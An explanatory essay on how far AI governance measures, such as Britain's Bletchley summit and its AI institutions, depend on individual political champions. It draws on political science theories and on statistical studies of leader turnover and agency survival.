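# Dependence of AI governance initiatives on individual political champions

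## What it means for a policy to depend on one person

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* describes the summit as his crowning moment. *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the effort behind it suggested a leader thinking about his legacy. Sunak lost office the following July, and two more prime ministers have since inherited what he began.

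AI governance means the rules, institutions and agreements through which governments try to steer how people build and use AI. Many such measures, including the Bletchley summit, began with a champion, meaning a person in or near power who puts unusual personal effort and authority into a measure. A minister who signs whatever the department drafts, or a leader who merely approves, is not a champion. Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, was evidently willing to have an AI bill in July 2024 but not yet to fight for it. He was set to announce the bill in that month's King's Speech, the ceremony in which a British government sets out its planned laws, but it was dropped at the last minute for reasons that GZERO Media describes as undisclosed.

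### Dependence as a counterfactual

Champion dependence is the degree to which a measure's adoption or survival would be less likely without one particular person. The test is a counterfactual: would the government have adopted the measure, or would the measure have lasted, if this person had not been there? For some outcome $O$, such as "the government adopts the measure", the dependence is

$$D = P(O \mid \text{champion present}) - P(O \mid \text{champion absent})$$

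A $D$ of zero means the person made no difference, even if they were publicly credited with the policy, while a $D$ close to one means nobody else would have done what they did.

The formula depends on what "absent" means. Without Sunak, Britain would still have had a prime minister in 2023, quite possibly another Conservative with the same officials and the same heavy press coverage of ChatGPT. So the right comparison is with an ordinary holder of the same job. The outcome also needs a date. If another leader would have called an AI summit in 2025, Sunak brought it forward by two years, which might matter a great deal or hardly at all.

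Dependence can also change as a measure moves from adoption to implementation to survival. Adoption is the decision to have the measure. Implementation is the work of hiring staff, finding money and getting other departments to cooperate. Survival means the measure is still in place some years later.

In an invented case, a science minister wants a national laboratory to test AI models before companies release them, but the rest of the cabinet is unenthusiastic. The chance that the cabinet agrees is 60% if this minister pushes for the laboratory and 10% if an ordinary minister holds the job. The laboratory then has to hire engineers at salaries the treasury is reluctant to approve. The chance that it is running within two years is 80% if the minister keeps pressing the treasury and 50% if nobody does. By then, insurers want to see the laboratory's results before they cover an AI product,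 and companies would complain if it closed. The chance that it is still working five years later is 90% if the minister stays and 85% if the minister leaves.

The policy's dependence on the minister is 50 percentage points at adoption, 30 at implementation and 5 at survival. Before the cabinet meets, the chance of ending up with a working laboratory is about 43% if the minister stays throughout and about 4% with an ordinary minister. Once the laboratory is running, the minister's departure barely reduces its chance of survival, because the insurers now provide the support that the minister once did.

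Even if a measure would never have existed without a particular person, it may not collapse when that person leaves. People easily infer the second claim from the first, but it needs its own evidence. A measure can also depend on one person to continue even if it didn't need that person to begin. Almost any government might agree to an annual conference, since it costs little and brings good publicity, but the conference might still lapse in the first year that nobody contacts the other governments to arrange it.

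### Who champions are and how they go

A head of government can summon foreign leaders, overrule a reluctant department and decide what everyone else in government treats as urgent, but their attention is limited. In Elliott's interview *Rishi Sunak On AI* (2026), Sunak says that a prime minister can have only "a handful of personal priorities" that the whole system recognises as such. Heads of government leave office when they lose elections, reach term limits or lose their own party's support. Starmer left in July 2026 without a general election. His party held a leadership contest with one contender, Andy Burnham, according to CBS News' *Andy Burnham to become U.K.'s prime minister Monday* (2026).

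Ministers have power over only one department and tend to leave sooner. Burnham made his first cabinet appointments on 20 July 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026), and the technology secretary left the government the same day (Young, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, 2026). Such reshuffles are most common in parliamentary systems and rarer where a legislature has to confirm appointments, as the Institute for Government notes of the United States. Britain's business and energy department, which lasted from 2016 to February 2023, had six secretaries of state (Institute for Government, 2023). Greg Clark served for almost half of that time, so the other five averaged well under a year each.

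An adviser has no authority to sign policy, so all of their power depends on the leader who listens to them. That power ends when the leader leaves, dismisses the adviser or starts listening to somebody else.

Officials decide which options reach the leader, and in Britain career civil servants stay on when the government changes. They can propose policies as well as carry them out. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and that Burnham's team then approved it. Officials also leave, through promotion, transfer or a better offer from industry, and newspapers seldom report it.

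A legislator can draft a bill, trade votes for it and, as a committee chair, decide when it gets a hearing, but the bill can't pass without other legislators' votes. Legislators leave office when they lose an election, retire or reach a term limit. They can also lose a committee chair while keeping their seat, and the chair may have been their main source of influence over the bill.

Champion exit is the loss of the relevant office, influence or interest, for any reason, so it includes champions who stay in their posts as well as all of these departures. Loss of interest is probably the hardest kind to observe, since prime ministers don't announce that they have become bored or busy. Sunak credits Starmer's government with carrying the AI agenda forward, but Elliott's impression was that Sunak thought Starmer lacked the capacity to make it an absolute priority. Sunak says governments in political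 trouble "start focusing on survival". He has since taken advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft, so he is not a neutral judge of how much attention AI deserves, but the mechanism he describes is plausible for any leader and any subject.

A champion can also lose influence while keeping the same title, or even while being promoted. Burnham promoted Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, to attend cabinet, and in the same week split AI policy among several departments. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), it is unclear how much of that work Narayan oversees day to day. If Narayan is a champion, his influence may have fallen even as his rank rose. An adviser who keeps the job but no longer attends the weekly meeting is in a similar position.

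### Who can undo what

A measure's institutional form, meaning its legal and organisational structure, determines who can undo it after its champion leaves and how hard that is.

| Form | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Summit series | The next host, or the guests who matter | Nobody offers to host, or leaders stay at home |
| Executive order (US) | A later president; sometimes Congress or a court | A new order, a law or a ruling |
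| Office inside a department | The head of government or the minister | A reorganisation |
| Budget line | Whoever passes the budget | A smaller figure, or none, next time |
| Statute | The legislature | A vote to repeal or amend |
| Treaty | Each state, for itself | Notice of withdrawal under the treaty's terms |

An executive order is a written directive from the US president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. The power comes with the office, so the next president has it too. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a president or a court voids or revokes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order at once but cannot repeal a statute alone. Agency policy statements and agency rules fall between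 the two. How easily a president can change a policy depends on which of these forms it took, according to FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, which draws on the same research service.

British prime ministers have a comparable freedom with departments. Section 1 of the *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* allows the monarch, who in practice acts on ministers' advice, to transfer functions between ministers by Order in Council, without a new Act of Parliament. White and Dunleavy (2010) argue in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* that prime ministers should keep this power because it lets them respond to new problems and signal their priorities. But it also lets a prime minister dismantle a department that a predecessor created. The main deterrent is cost, with the Institute for Government putting the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million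 in lost productivity while staff adjust.

The table runs only roughly from weak to strong. A statute can require an office to exist while the budget leaves it with three employees. A treaty can also be easier to leave than a statute is to repeal. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress.

### Formal and functional survival

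A measure survives formally if it still exists in law or as an organisation. It survives functionally if it still does what its founders created it to do and has the mandate, staff and money to do it. The office with three employees survives formally but not functionally.

The Government Digital Service, a British unit set up in 2011 to modernise online public services, shows how hard functional survival can be to judge. The unit has formally survived. Ball attributes its early success to the power of the Cabinet Office, which let it put pressure on reluctant departments, and points out that Burnham has moved it to the culture department, which has little clout. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, also regrets the move, but notes that the service struggled to achieve digital transformation from the Cabinet Office as well. If Dunlop is right,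 the service had less to lose from moving to a weak department than Ball's account implies. An analyst would want to know which departments it can still overrule before concluding that it has survived functionally.

A government function can also survive the abolition of its department, at least on paper. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) abolishes DSIT and transfers its work to other departments, with AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, going to the Cabinet Office. The institute was still operating at the end of November, when its directors signed de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on a website that still listed it as part of DSIT. Its place in the Cabinet Office may not be permanent, because successive prime ministers have reorganised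 that department to suit their own priorities, according to the Institute for Government. Reorganisations can also delay work even when every function survives. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

### A new leader or a new party

Party turnover is a change in the governing party or coalition. It can happen with or without a champion's exit, and the two call for different remedies. A champion does best to build support across parties if measures lapse because the other party dislikes them, but to look for a committed successor if they lapse because nobody left in government cares about them.

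The change of government in July 2024 is little help in telling these apart, because Sunak and his party left office together. If one of his measures had lapsed that August, the reason might have been that Labour disliked it, or that Labour had no objection but no one in Downing Street made the effort to continue it. The timing of the lapse would fit both explanations, so it could not show which was correct.

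Political scientists have collected data on this problem. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) classifies changes of leader by whether the new leader's main support comes from different groups in society than the predecessor's did. The codebook entry *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, bases its definition on the groups whose support lets a leader take and keep power. The change from Sunak to Starmer should count as a change in source of support, but the change from Starmer to Burnham should not, because both are Labour.

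The July 2026 handover is therefore more informative. Burnham scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme within about a week, and a change of party cannot explain it. This partly shows that the scheme depended on Starmer, but Burnham had also publicly opposed the compulsory version when Starmer proposed it, and he wanted the money for a tax cut on electricity bills. An indifferent successor might have let the scheme continue. The abolition of DSIT is even harder to interpret, because if City AM's sources are right and the plan came from officials, it may have had little to do with either leader. In general, a successor from the same party doesn't offer much protection either. In February 2023, Sunak abolished the last two departments that Theresa May, a fellow Conservative, had created.

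It sometimes takes several cases to show whether a policy depends on a person or a party. The Congressional Research Service describes an order that required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. The elder George Bush issued it, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, the younger Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Each reversal followed a change of both president and party, so any one of them is as ambiguous as July 2024. But the policy followed the party across all four presidents, which makes their personal views an unlikely explanation.

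### Checking a goal against several futures

Planners who distrust any single forecast often use robustness analysis, in which they write down several different futures and check whether a goal is worth pursuing in each. Someone working on AI policy might combine fast or slow technical progress with friendly or hostile relations between the great powers, which gives four futures, and find that a regular summit at which companies report on their safety work would be useful in all four. But if the summit happens only because one prime minister insists on it, the analysis has left out the thing most likely to go wrong, because all four futures assume that the prime minister stays in office. Adding the possibility that the prime minister leaves makes eight futures, and in four of them there may be no summit. Whether the goal is still worth the effort depends on how likely the prime minister is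 to leave and how much of the summit would survive, so the planner needs to discount the goal's value for that risk instead of only passing or failing it.

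## Theories of why individuals matter and what outlasts them

The most widely used account of how one person gets a measure adopted is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984 after studying the US federal government. The framework deals mainly with adoption, and political scientists have mostly used other theories to explain why some measures outlast their champions. Those theories look at who must consent to a change, how agencies are designed and who comes to benefit from a policy.

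### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that experts, officials and campaigners develop, often over years and often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from interest groups.

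Major change becomes possible in a "window of opportunity", when policymakers are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists and they have a motive to choose it, all at the same time. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares this to a space launch, which the controllers abort unless every condition is right.

Policy entrepreneurs join the streams. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change. They develop a proposal before anyone in power wants it and spend years getting officials and experts used to it. When some event draws attention to a suitable problem, they present the proposal as the answer. The proposal has to be ready beforehand because attention moves on too quickly for anyone to design one from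 scratch.

Unlike a champion, a policy entrepreneur may be an academic or a lobbyist with no formal power, but one person can fill both roles. Cairney cites a study of London's road congestion charge in which the mayor framed the problem and was also the person who had to be persuaded. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Later studies, which Cairney admits are patchy, suggest that in smaller settings they can be more like Poseidon and move the sea. A summit or a new unit in a leader's office is probably a small setting, even in a large country, because few people have to agree to it.

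Passing a law usually takes more than one policy window. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a revision of Kingdon's framework in which an issue reaches the agenda during one window and a decision is made during another. In a 2024 version, the agenda window produces only a political commitment, and other people then have to bargain and build a coalition. Starmer's AI bill of July 2024 seems to have reached only the commitment stage.

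### A new issue such as AI in 2023

On an old issue such as farm subsidies, established groups control both how people define the problem and which institutions deal with it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this a policy monopoly. When ChatGPT made AI front-page news in the winter of 2022–23, few governments had anything like a policy monopoly for advanced AI. Few had a detailed proposal either, though the European Union had been working on a draft law since 2021. A leader could define the problem as catastrophic risk, lost jobs, biased decisions or falling behind China. Kingdon's framework therefore implies that an individual should matter more than usual to whether and how a government acts on a new issue, and that the resulting measure will start with few defenders apart from its champion.

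But AI companies were already well organised. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé summarises, call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they are active in all three streams. They draw attention to some problems rather than others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research.

The people AI might harm are much less organised. Theories of how problems reach the agenda tend to assume that injured people will organise and name a culprit, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) points out that widely spread harms from AI may produce neither an organisation nor a culprit. It proposes measuring this "standing gap" by comparing the groups a policy document names with the people who drafted it or gave evidence. General public concern only partly fills the gap. A 2024 study by Schiff, which Signé also reports, found that public attention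 on social media preceded attention in Congress to AI's economic effects, but not to AI ethics.

The framework works differently where politics is less competitive. According to *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), top-down directives such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 drive the streams in the Gulf monarchies. An AI policy there hardly needs to wait for a window if the ruler is interested, so it should be unusually dependent on the ruler staying interested.

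### Would somebody else have done it?

The structural reply is that policy windows produce champions. When voters and journalists are all asking about AI, some ambitious politician will see an advantage in acting. If the one who acted had been out of office, another would have acted instead. $D$, the measure's dependence on the champion, would be close to zero if this is right.

Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, gives a rough test for this, which is to imagine how the other available people would have performed in the same circumstances. Suppose that the champion was certain to act and that $n$ other people might have acted instead, each with an independent probability $q$. $D$ is then the chance that none of them would have:

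$$D = (1-q)^n$$

With five possible substitutes who each had a 20% chance of acting, $D$ is about 0.33. With only one, it is 0.8. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a recession could distract all five at once, and this correlation raises $D$. But some of the five may have stayed out only because the champion had already claimed the subject, in which case their inactivity would make them look less willing than they were.

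Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows for major change open, but most of them close before anyone uses them. This counts against the idea that a replacement champion always turns up. It doesn't show that a champion would have made the difference, though, because a window can also close for lack of a workable proposal.

Better evidence comes from comparing places where similar windows opened. Mintrom (1997), in *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation*, did this for school choice laws in the American states. He surveyed people in each state about whether a policy entrepreneur was active there and how intensely, then used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a state that has not yet acted will do so in a given year. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Mintrom*, active entrepreneurs significantly raised the chance that a state would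 consider and adopt such a law between 1987 and 1992, after controlling for the state's own characteristics and its neighbours' choices. Vallett (2021), in *Policy entrepreneurs have more power in the policy process*, found that an entrepreneur's influence was the most important factor in whether state legislatures adopted Erin's Law, which concerns teaching children about sexual abuse.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because entrepreneurs tend to appear where government already seems receptive, according to the notes on Mintrom. A campaigner with limited time would go to the states most likely to agree. Control variables help only if they capture that receptiveness. According to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024), researchers also often attribute to individual action whatever structural explanations fail to explain. That remainder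 could just as well be due to luck or an unmeasured cause. Greenstein warns of a related circular argument, in which a person's success is the only evidence that the situation was open to change, and that openness is then used to explain the success.

The most convincing test of whether champions matter would be to remove them at random. Deaths and illnesses come close to this, and some statistical studies of leaders use them. For AI, an analyst could look at governments that faced the same news in 2023 without a champion. If most of them adopted similar measures within a year or two, the champions elsewhere look replaceable. However, governments also copy each other, so a champion in one country may have supplied the policy that the others adopted. And even if another leader would have hosted an AI summit, it might not have been about catastrophic risk.

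### Who has to agree to a reversal

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains the durability of policies without reference to anyone's enthusiasm. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Changing a law in Greece takes a vote of one parliament, while in the United States it takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the president. A policy can be replaced only by an alternative that every veto player prefers, and there are usually fewer such alternatives when there are more veto players or their preferences are further apart.

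Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much safety testing the law requires of AI developers, and each player prefers the option nearer its own favourite. The law starts at 0. The president, who is the champion, wants 8, the Senate wants 7 and the House wants 3. For the House, moving the law to 6 is exactly as bad as leaving it at 0, so the best the president can get is a law just below 6, rounded here to 6.

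The president then leaves, and the successor wants 2. The House would agree to cut the law, but the Senate won't, because any cut moves it further from the 7 the Senate prefers. The law stays at 6 even though its champion has gone and two of the three players want to cut it. If an election later moves the Senate's preference to 5, the Senate will accept any cut that leaves the law above 4, so the successor can cut it almost to 4.

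In this example, the House forced the champion to compromise but does nothing to protect the law afterwards. Its position lies between the successor's and the Senate's, so any change that suits both suits the House too. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Counting the bodies that approved a measure can therefore exaggerate how safe it is.

In a British-style system where one party has a majority, Tsebelis counts only one veto player, the governing party. A British AI statute should therefore be much easier to repeal after another party takes power than an American one. It should still have some protection from a change of leader within the party, since the new leader needs the same MPs' votes. Tsebelis leaves influential ministers out of the basic count because they exist in some systems and not others. A champion who can block a repeal through personal influence acts as an extra veto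 player until they leave.

### Designing an agency against its future enemies

Tsebelis's theory takes the rules as given, while Terry Moe, another American political scientist, asked why people choose one structure for an agency over another. Wikisum's *Moe*, a student summary of a chapter he published in 1989, sets out his argument. Groups that have just won a political fight know their opponents may be in power in a few years. To protect their new agency, they write its mandate and procedures into detailed law and fill it with professionals who will resist interference. They also limit the number of political appointees and try to put the agency somewhere safe within government. This makes the agency more rigid than they would like if they were sure of staying in power.

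Their opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, such as appeals, opportunities for delay, and ways for politicians to intervene. Presidents then add their own controls to make the agency follow their priorities. Moe thinks this is why American agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, are so often badly designed for their official purpose. The original choices tend to last longer than later ones, so an agency may formally survive for decades with the defects it acquired in its first negotiation.

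In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe later objected to theories that treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone. He argued that some institutions benefit the people with the power to impose them and harm others. If so, opponents will look for chances to weaken an AI regulator from its first day, and its designers have to plan for them.

A champion in a hurry may not be able to secure this protection, because most of it requires a statute. Howell and Lewis (2002) note that presidents who cannot persuade Congress to build an agency often create one themselves. Such an agency is as easy for the next president to control as it is for its creator. According to Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation*, appointees partly get around this by passing authority down to like-minded civil servants, especially in the last months before another party takes over, and court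 doctrine and interest groups can make these transfers hard to reverse. Even a statutory agency can disappear if enough people agree. Lewis (2004), in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, records that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when its functions went to the State Department.

### Policies that create their own beneficiaries

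Paul Pierson asked in the 1990s why Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both wanted a much smaller welfare state, had cut so little of it. He argued that existing programmes had changed the politics around them, an effect known as policy feedback. A programme pays people or gives them rights, and they plan their lives or businesses around it. They then have a reason to organise, and sometimes the money to do so. By the time a hostile leader arrives, cutting the programme would impose an obvious loss on an organised group, while the savings would be spread thinly over everybody else.

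Eric Patashnik applied similar reasoning to American reforms meant to serve the general public. After Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, it closed the old regulator, and airlines reorganised their networks around the new rules, so going back would have been very disruptive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the same committees and lobbyists remained in place, and Congress gradually restored many of the breaks. Both reforms passed over strong opposition, so how hard they were to pass doesn't explain why airline deregulation held up so much better.

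An AI testing requirement might create beneficiaries in a similar way. Auditing firms would earn money from it, and developers who had already paid to comply might not want new rivals to escape the cost. But this takes years, and the champion may have left by then. People who avoid an accident because of a safety rule also don't know they benefited, so they are unlikely to defend the rule. Feedback can work against a measure if it is costly enough that companies organise to oppose it before anyone depends on it.

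### The price of acting quickly

A leader who acts alone can act quickly because few others have to consent, and a successor can reverse the decision for the same reason. Tsebelis describes, for example, how the European Community's member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years of the Single European Act of 1987, which let them decide many questions by qualified majority instead of unanimity. Such a rule generally makes laws easier to replace as well as to pass.

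The imaginary president above, given the legal power, could have ordered testing at 8 immediately, without asking Congress. The successor would have cut it to 2. Suppose the law takes two years to pass, the president leaves then, and each year counts in proportion to how much testing it has. Over ten years the order is worth $2 \times 8 + 8 \times 2 = 32$, and the law is worth $8 \times 6 = 48$. If the president stays for six years, the order is worth 56, more than the law. The order is also worth more if the president leaves after two years but the bill has only a 50% chance of passing, since the law's expected value is then 24.

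Champions can sometimes issue an order at once and ask Congress for a law afterwards, but the order may make the law seem less urgent.

Durability isn't always good, either. As Tsebelis says, whether someone should want stability depends on whether they like the status quo. This matters for AI because the technology changes fast. The Senate can block updates to a law as well as its repeal, so a law that applies only to models above a fixed size might stay in force long after developers have learned to build dangerous smaller ones.

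### When a strong champion makes survival harder

Personal effort can also make a measure more vulnerable. A leader who campaigns on an AI institute makes it recognisable as their own project. A successor from the other party may then benefit from closing it, even if they don't object to its work, and a rival from the same party may prefer to start something new. This effect is hard to separate from ordinary disagreement about policy, and it can be overcome. Republicans attached Barack Obama's name to his 2010 health law as an insult, but their main attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate by one vote in 2017, after millions of people had gained insurance through it.

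A champion can also do harm by driving out staff. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, model what happens when presidents make policy centrally and impose it on agencies. Officials who care about policy lose motivation, and some resign rather than implement decisions they dislike. Moderates are the most likely to leave. More extreme officials may wait for a president they prefer, so after control has alternated between two extreme presidents, mainly extremists and poor performers remain. These are results from a mathematical model, not measurements, but the danger for a new AI office is clear because it depends on scarce experts who can find work elsewhere.

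Some tactics that help a measure pass also leave it with few supporters. Signé describes research by Johannesson and Qvist on entrepreneurs who keep opponents out of the discussion, or who present a reform in small steps so that decision-makers commit before they see its full extent. People who were excluded or misled have little reason to defend the reform once its sponsor is gone.

### Predictions for AI measures

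These theories make fairly definite predictions about what should happen when a champion leaves and the successor is indifferent or hostile.

| AI measure | Who must agree to end it | Who would lose by it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| International summit series | The next host | Few people with money at stake | Lapses or loses its original purpose |
| Presidential order requiring safety reports | The new president | Few, at first | A hostile successor revokes it quickly |
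| Testing institute without a statute | The head of government | Its staff, and any companies or agencies that use its results | Survives if other bodies already rely on it |
| Free computing for researchers, under an executive programme | The new president | Universities and chip suppliers | Survives, perhaps under a new name |
| US statute requiring safety reports | House, Senate and president | Few | Stays in law, but enforcement weakens |
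| The same statute in Britain | The governing party | Few | Survives a new leader better than a new party |

The theories differ most on the computing programme and the American reporting statute. Veto player theory implies that the statute should be safer, because a president can end the programme alone, whereas policy feedback theory favours the programme, because it has recipients who would complain and the statute has hardly any. If hostile presidents tend to keep such programmes but stop enforcing reporting laws, analysts should pay more attention to who benefits from a measure than to how many people must vote to repeal it.

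## Statistical studies of leaders' departures and policy survival

Economists and political scientists have tested parts of these theories using data on national leaders, government agencies, executive orders and spending programmes, but none of the data concern AI. Most of the studies examined a change of party rather than the loss of a person, and counted a measure as surviving if it still formally existed.

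### When a leader dies in office

Comparing a country before and after a leader leaves doesn't show what the leader contributed, because the country's performance affects who leaves. American incumbents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If growth picks up after voters remove a government in a recession, the economy might have been about to recover anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Heart attacks and plane crashes have little to do with the state of the economy, so the timing of these departures is close to random.

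Jones and Olken listed 1,108 leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to events in the country, and had enough data on 57 of the other 77 deaths.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They didn't test whether growth rose or fell overall, since losing a good leader should lower it and losing a bad one should raise it. They tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than usual. If $b_i$ and $a_i$ are average growth before and after death $i$, their statistic is

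$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2/T}$$

where $Z$ is the number of deaths, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the country's yearly growth and $T$ is five years. The bottom of the fraction is the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce, so $J$ should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

The test statistic was 1.31, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranked the change after each death against changes in the same country at other times, gave a probability of about 2%. When Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

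The excess of $J$ over 1 also shows how much leaders matter. If a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's, then a leader who is one standard deviation better changes yearly growth by

$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}}$$

With $\sigma$ at about 6 percentage points, $\theta$ is about 1.5 points a year. Over a decade, that would make a country about 16% richer.

The test compares each leader with their successor, so it detects no effect if both would have governed in the same way, however powerful they were.

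Jones and Olken then divided the deaths by type of government. For 29 autocrats, $J$ was 1.62 and the estimated effect rose to 2.1 points a year. The effect was especially clear among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. For 22 democratic leaders, $J$ was 1.00. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders affect growth where institutions do little to constrain them.

The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. With only 22 deaths, $J$ would have to reach about 1.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss an effect as large as the one in the full sample. A significant result for autocrats and an insignificant one for democrats also don't show that the two groups differ. In a simple test, the difference would be significant only if one $J$ were about twice the other, and the ratio is 1.6. Easterly and Pennings later estimated growth effects for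 individual leaders and found that those in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have a statistically significant effect than those in democracies, and that many of the leaders who did have one were surprising.

Jones and Olken wrote in the abstract of their 2003 draft that growth tended to improve substantially after an autocrat died. The evidence for this claim was weaker in their 2005 version, where growth rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points after an autocrat's death, compared with a fall of 0.5 points after the death of a democratic leader. The difference was not statistically significant.

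Economic growth is also only distantly related to what a champion of AI policy does. Jones and Olken point out that a leader might change many policies without affecting something as large as the national economy. They also examined policies directly and found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no robust effect on government spending, trade or armed conflict. They had tariff data for only 16 of the deaths. The lack of a measurable effect on growth in democracies is therefore very little evidence about whether a prime minister matters to a summit or a testing institute.

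This comes closer than the other work on turnover described here to isolating the loss of a person, but it doesn't measure whether any policy survived, formally or functionally.

### How often agencies end

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 US government agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman had compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, and so missed any agency created and abolished between those years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more vulnerable to termination.

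Lewis instead used the federal government's manual, which lists abolished agencies in an appendix. Of the 426 agencies he found that began between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but it is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year.

Lewis then estimated how different conditions changed that yearly risk. It was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because fewer of an agency's defenders could then block its abolition. Together, his coefficients imply that an agency created under one party's full control was about 2.8 times as likely to end in a given year once the other party had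 full control. He calculates that such an agency was about 20% less likely to last ten years.

These results measure the effects of party. Lewis's closest measure of the arrival of a new person was a variable for the start of a new administration, whatever its party. A new administration raised the risk by about 25%, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant at the 5% level. Some of these new presidents had probably never heard of the agency or its original sponsor.

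Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, as Tsebelis's theory would predict. But agencies with broad support are also more likely to be created by statute, and Lewis did not measure support directly. The statute may therefore account for only part of the difference.

Lewis measured formal survival. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Neither a new name alone nor a transfer of the whole agency to a larger one counted. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, counts as terminated even though Congress gave its remaining functions to a new board in the transport department when it abolished the commission. An agency that kept its name but lost nearly all its staff would count as surviving. His 59% could therefore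 overstate or understate the share of agencies that stopped doing their jobs.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, is a similar study of federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the party composition of Congress after a programme's enactment strongly affected how long it lasted and how large it was. Because they measured size as well as duration, they came closer to measuring functional survival. But they studied turnover across a whole legislature, which can't show what happens when a programme's one committed sponsor retires.

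### Ministers and the agencies they inherit

The British evidence is more informative about individuals. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examines how executive agencies fared between 1989 and 2012 after changes of government, prime minister and departmental minister. These agencies are semi-separate units that carry out government work under a minister. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, apparently to make their own mark, and media attention made this more likely.

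An agency's performance against its targets did not affect its risk of closure, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

British ministers change jobs often while the same party stays in power, so this finding is directly relevant to what happens when a champion leaves. It also fits the idea that politicians are tempted to target measures closely associated with their predecessors. As with Lewis, though, the outcome measured is formal survival.

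Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers, such as regulators and expert committees, but excluded executive agencies. They found that between 1985 and 2008, a change of party had no effect on whether a body closed. Right-wing governments and heavily indebted ones closed more of them. Bodies that regulated an industry lasted longer than others, as did non-ministerial departments and executive non-departmental public bodies, which are two of the more substantial legal forms.

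This is hard to explain with veto player theory, which gives such bodies little protection from a new majority. Greasley and Hanretty argue that closing a regulator harms a government even when nobody can block the closure. Investors may take it as a sign that the government doesn't keep its promises, and demand better terms before they put money into the industry. An AI regulator might get the same protection if companies had invested heavily in reliance on its rules, but a body that only gives ministers expert advice probably wouldn't.

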